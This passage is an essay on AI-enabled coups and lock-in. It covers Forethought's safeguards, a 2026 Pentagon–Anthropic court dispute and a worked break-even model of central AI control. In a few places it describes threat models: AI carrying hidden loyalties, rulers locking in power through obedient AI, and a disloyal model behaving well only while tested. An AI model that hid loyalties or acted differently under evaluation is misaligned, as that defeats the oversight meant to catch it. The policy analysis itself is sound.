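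Forethought supports its case with reasoning and imagined scenarios, and does not estimate how likely a coup is. Its most dramatic scenarios depend on armies handing control to machines without adequate safeguards. A leader could also gain power more slowly, under conditions that are much easier to meet. Governments lack the staff to use many of their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour could let a leader watch more people and enforce neglected laws against opponents. If the state could also fund itself with taxes from AI companies, it would have less reason to keep voters prosperous. Oil-rich countries often have this problem, which economists call the resource curse.

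#### What Forethought would do about it

Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties, and stay out of party politics when they work for the government. It says no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Armies should use AI from several independent companies to develop their systems, so that one corrupted model could not compromise them all. Developers should log how their own staff use AI, let outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and have security strong enough to stop even their own senior executives.

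A leader could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Powerful people also have a reason to support safeguards now, since none of them knows who will be able to abuse the technology later.

Forethought thinks a single leading project would make a coup much more likely, and wants governments to avoid creating such a project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Choussat thinks controlling cheap weapons requires some concentration of power, so the two could agree that centralization is justified only when necessary and still disagree about whether to build the project.

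### The narrow corridor

A state can also be too weak to protect its citizens' freedom. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. It warns of a "despotic Leviathan", in which AI lets the state watch and control everyone, and an "absent Leviathan", in which private groups with powerful AI leave the state unable to govern.

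Central control of AI pushes a country towards despotism. Governments can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates, but AI chips do many kinds of work, and a government may have to look at the work itself to know whether someone is using them dangerously. Unrestricted spread pushes a country towards lawlessness, because people would stop relying on the police and courts if any gang could shut down a city's power.

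Bullock and colleagues expect AI to change government at three levels. Software could take over many of the decisions in which individual officials now use judgement to apply rules. Agencies could reorganise around large automated systems, leaving fewer people who understand how the agency reaches its decisions. AI could also change elections and public consultation, for better or worse, by altering how citizens tell governments what they want.

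Strong AI does not automatically make a strong state. Bullock and colleagues mention a government that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. A government like this would probably struggle to run either a police state or a good licensing system.

The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody can measure how close a country is to either side. It is still a useful reminder that less government control does not always mean more freedom. A country can also go from one failure to the other, as in Buterin's warning that frightened people will accept a ruler who offers protection. A terrible attack using a widely available model could lead to harsher controls than a government would have dared to propose beforehand.

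### Who restrains whom: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Forethought recommends that AI companies use their contracts to limit what governments do with AI. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two such limits, and the Pentagon punished the company.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI would make possible.

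On 24 February 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

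Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
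|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage Claude | Yes, under a broader law that does not require a bad motive |
| Did it matter that Anthropic could not reach models already in use? | Yes, it undermined the government's main argument | Not much, because Anthropic still shapes each new version through training |
| Was the government punishing criticism? | Yes, which violated the First Amendment | No, it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
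| Result | The judge struck down the label and the wider ban | The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the two-judge majority in Washington, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). One reason for this fear was that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

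Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She wrote in September that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

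On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What the dispute reveals about checks on power

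Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its written limits. If officials had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a whistleblower or a newspaper, if at all.

The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to even this much private control. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters have no way to remove Amodei, as they can a president. The Pentagon also fears that a supplier might shape a model's behaviour for its own purposes, which resembles Forethought's warning about hidden loyalties, though Anthropic stated its two limits openly.

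Forethought's basic rule, that AI should obey the law, would not have settled the dispute, because the law might have permitted the uses the Pentagon wanted. The dispute was also over who should decide on such uses until legislation addressed them. A statute on surveillance or autonomous weapons would be better than a company's terms of service, because it would bind every supplier and legislators would answer to voters for it.

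The dispute also exposes a problem with using several suppliers. It protects the state if one model is corrupt, but it also lets officials replace a company that refuses their demands. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because other companies had not raised the same concerns. With a single project, the leaders would be harder to replace, but the government could try to take it over. Common rules for all suppliers would solve more of this problem than choosing between one supplier and several.

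The courts did restrain the government, but slowly. The California judgment came six months after Trump's order. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. Forethought expects abuses of AI to be more likely in emergencies, which is also when judges are most reluctant to overrule the armed forces.

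### Why some people think concentrated power would be tolerable

People who fear cheap weapons more than tyranny can accept nearly all of this and still favour central control. One example is Choussat, who thinks most people might live well under a joint American and Chinese monopoly.

If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger, giving everyone alive today the current average income would cost 0.1% of world output. A ruler would need only a little goodwill to pay for that, and if a committee ruled, a few generous members might be enough.

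By contrast, the unrestricted spread of AI could lead to mass death. A weapon's price is a poor guide to how many people it can kill. An engineered disease, for example, could cost far less than a nuclear bomb and kill many more people. On this view, a monopoly might leave humanity with a much worse future than it could have had, but most people would be alive and comfortable.

Some supporters add that concentrating AI need not mean concentrating political control. A country could keep very few powerful systems and have its legislature set their goals by vote. This would be much better than rule by one person, but the most dangerous period would come first, while the project was being built and its leaders knew more about it than the legislators who were supposed to direct it.

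#### Replies to the tolerable-monopoly argument

Abundance makes it easier for rulers to be cruel as well as generous. Rulers have often persecuted people because of religion, ideology or revenge, and greater wealth would not have removed these motives. In the past, some officials and soldiers softened or resisted cruel orders. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would not need human officials or soldiers, and Forethought warns that this could lead to atrocities. Someone who took power by deceiving colleagues and breaking the law is also unlikely to be kinder than average.

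The resource curse is evidence against relying on abundance, and AI could generate much more income than oil while needing even fewer workers. The evidence is mixed, since some Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous public services but few political rights. But those rulers still have to worry about unrest, and AI might free a future ruler from that worry.

A second problem is lock-in, which could make any distribution of power permanent. Tyrannies have ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of their generals. AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely and put down any opposition. In the tolerable-monopoly argument, lock-in matters mainly because it limits how good the future can be. But if the ruler were cruel, the suffering could also continue indefinitely.

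A kind ruler could still make terrible mistakes. Most societies have at some point accepted slavery or denied women legal rights, and people who disagreed had to argue, organise and sometimes fight to change this. Under a monopoly, dissenters would have to persuade the ruler. A generous income would not help anyone the ruler did not think mattered, which could include animals or conscious AI systems.

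Forethought's note on world government roughly compares political arrangements by how many people's values they represent. Replacing one ruler with a system that represents 100 million people raises that number by eight orders of magnitude. Going from a coalition of democracies with hundreds of millions of people to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. By this measure, Forethought considers avoiding autocracy far more important than including every country.

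The United States has about 340 million people, so an American democracy that controlled the strongest AI would already represent more than eight factors of ten. Adding allies would raise the score only slightly. The main reason to include them is therefore that they could resist if the American government became authoritarian, which could return the score to zero.

Counting people is a crude way to measure moral diversity, because a hundred million people may share the same prejudice and elected governments do not represent all their citizens equally. Forethought also points out that neither a coalition nor a world democracy would directly represent future generations, animals or digital minds. The comparison is strongest against one-person rule, where one person's mistaken value could affect everyone.

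### A break-even case

Whether central control is worth the danger depends on how much it changes the risks of misuse and concentrated power, and on how bad each outcome would be. The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Outcome | Chance without central control | Chance with central control | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | 6% | 2% | −4 |
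| Harmful lock-in | 1% | 4% | +3 |
| Major war | 1% | 2% | +1 |

If all three outcomes are equally bad, the two policies tie. Central control removes four percentage points of risk and adds four.

Now let catastrophic misuse and war each count as a loss of 1, and let L be the loss from lock-in. Central control is better when

4 > 3L + 1

which means when L is less than 1. If lock-in is half as bad as catastrophic misuse, the added risks count for 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and control wins. If lock-in is twice as bad, they count for 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, and control loses clearly.

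People who believe that abundance would make rulers generous will choose a lower value for L than people who think lock-in could mean centuries of cruelty. The value also depends on what catastrophic misuse means. Survivors might rebuild after an attack that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but lock-in by definition cannot be undone. An attack that killed everyone would be just as permanent as lock-in. A person who expects most misuse catastrophes to leave survivors therefore has more reason to put L above 1.

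The probabilities matter as much as how bad each outcome would be. Suppose American controls did not stop Chinese companies from publishing dangerous models, so the chance of catastrophic misuse fell by only two percentage points, to 4%, instead of by four. Control would then be worthwhile only if lock-in were less than a third as bad as misuse.

The case for central control is stronger if lock-in is more likely without it than assumed. Forethought warns that executives or officials could seize power even if several companies had similar AI. If the chance of lock-in without central control were 3% instead of 1%, control would raise that chance by only one percentage point, and would be worthwhile unless lock-in were at least three times as bad as misuse. A critic therefore has to show that central control makes a takeover more likely than leaving the same technology with a few private companies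 would.

### Which safeguards would change the numbers

Some safeguards could lower the risk of lock-in without giving up much protection against misuse, but each has a drawback or could fail.

| Safeguard | Risk it mainly reduces | How it could fail | Cost for preventing misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided keys | Lock-in | One leader chooses all the keyholders | Slower decisions |
| Legislative and court oversight | Lock-in | Judges and legislators act too late or defer to the executive | Some delay, and a greater risk of leaks |
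| Allied vetoes | Lock-in and war | The leading state ignores them | Deadlock in an emergency |
| Expiry dates | Lock-in | The government keeps renewing its powers | Controls may end before defences are ready |
| Independent testers | Lock-in, misuse and accidents | The project withholds access or has much better AI | More people know how the models work |

Divided keys would require several people to approve the use of the strongest AI. Forethought suggests sending orders for military AI through several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judge who could block the orders. The benefit depends on how independent those people are. Suppose each of three keyholders has a 50% chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, all three approve it one time in eight. If the president appointed all three and they always agree, they approve it half the time, the same as a single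 keyholder would.

Legislators and judges can make a leader explain a decision in public, but they need to understand the technology. Forethought proposes giving legislators and oversight bodies access to the same strategic AI as the executive, and building technical expertise in the legislature. Making oversight fast enough is harder. If the trend METR measured continued, the length of task that AI can complete would roughly triple in six months, which is how long Anthropic waited for its California judgment. A law could let courts suspend an order within days, or make emergency powers lapse unless a judge confirmed them.

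Allied vetoes might reduce the risk of war as well as lock-in, since other countries would have less to fear from a project that needed several governments' permission to act. A veto would be much stronger if the ally could withhold something the project needed, as the Netherlands and Taiwan could. Britain has no comparable control over the chip supply chain, so its veto would need another physical basis, such as holding one of the codes needed to keep the chips running. Such a veto would do little to reassure China, which would still see a project run by America's friends.

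Expiry dates would force a government to defend its controls regularly. They work best when the controls lapse automatically unless the legislature votes to renew them. But a government can always point to another threat, and some of those threats will be real. If vaccines and DNA screening were not ready when the controls ended, the original danger would return. An expiry date would also do little to restrain a leader who had already gained enough power to ignore the legislature.

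Independent testers could look for hidden loyalties as well as dangerous skills. Forethought wants them to examine a model's inner workings, its training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. Testing only the finished model would be less useful, because a disloyal AI could behave well during the test. Testers would also need a legal right of access, which Britain's AI Security Institute lacks.

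Suppose, continuing with the invented figures, that safeguards cut the chance of lock-in under central control from 4% to 2% and removed the added risk of war, but also slowed the government's response, raising the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 3%. Central control would then reduce the risk of misuse by three percentage points and increase the risk of lock-in by one. It would be worthwhile as long as lock-in was less than three times as bad as misuse.

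The safeguards might not last, however. If there were an even chance that a leader would remove them, the average chances would be 2.5% for misuse, 3% for lock-in and 1.5% for war. Control would be better when

3.5 > 2L + 0.5

so lock-in would have to be less than 1.5 times as bad as misuse.

| Central control with | Value of L at which the policies tie |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 |
| Safeguards that have an even chance of lasting | 1.5 |
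| Safeguards that always last | 3 |

Most of the benefit in this example depends on the safeguards surviving a leader who wants to remove them. Divided keys in the hardware and chips in allied countries would be harder to undo than a presidential promise or an internal company rule. Any safeguard would have to be in place before the project gained a decisive strategic advantage, because after that its leaders could dismiss the testers, ignore the courts and seize the allies' chips.
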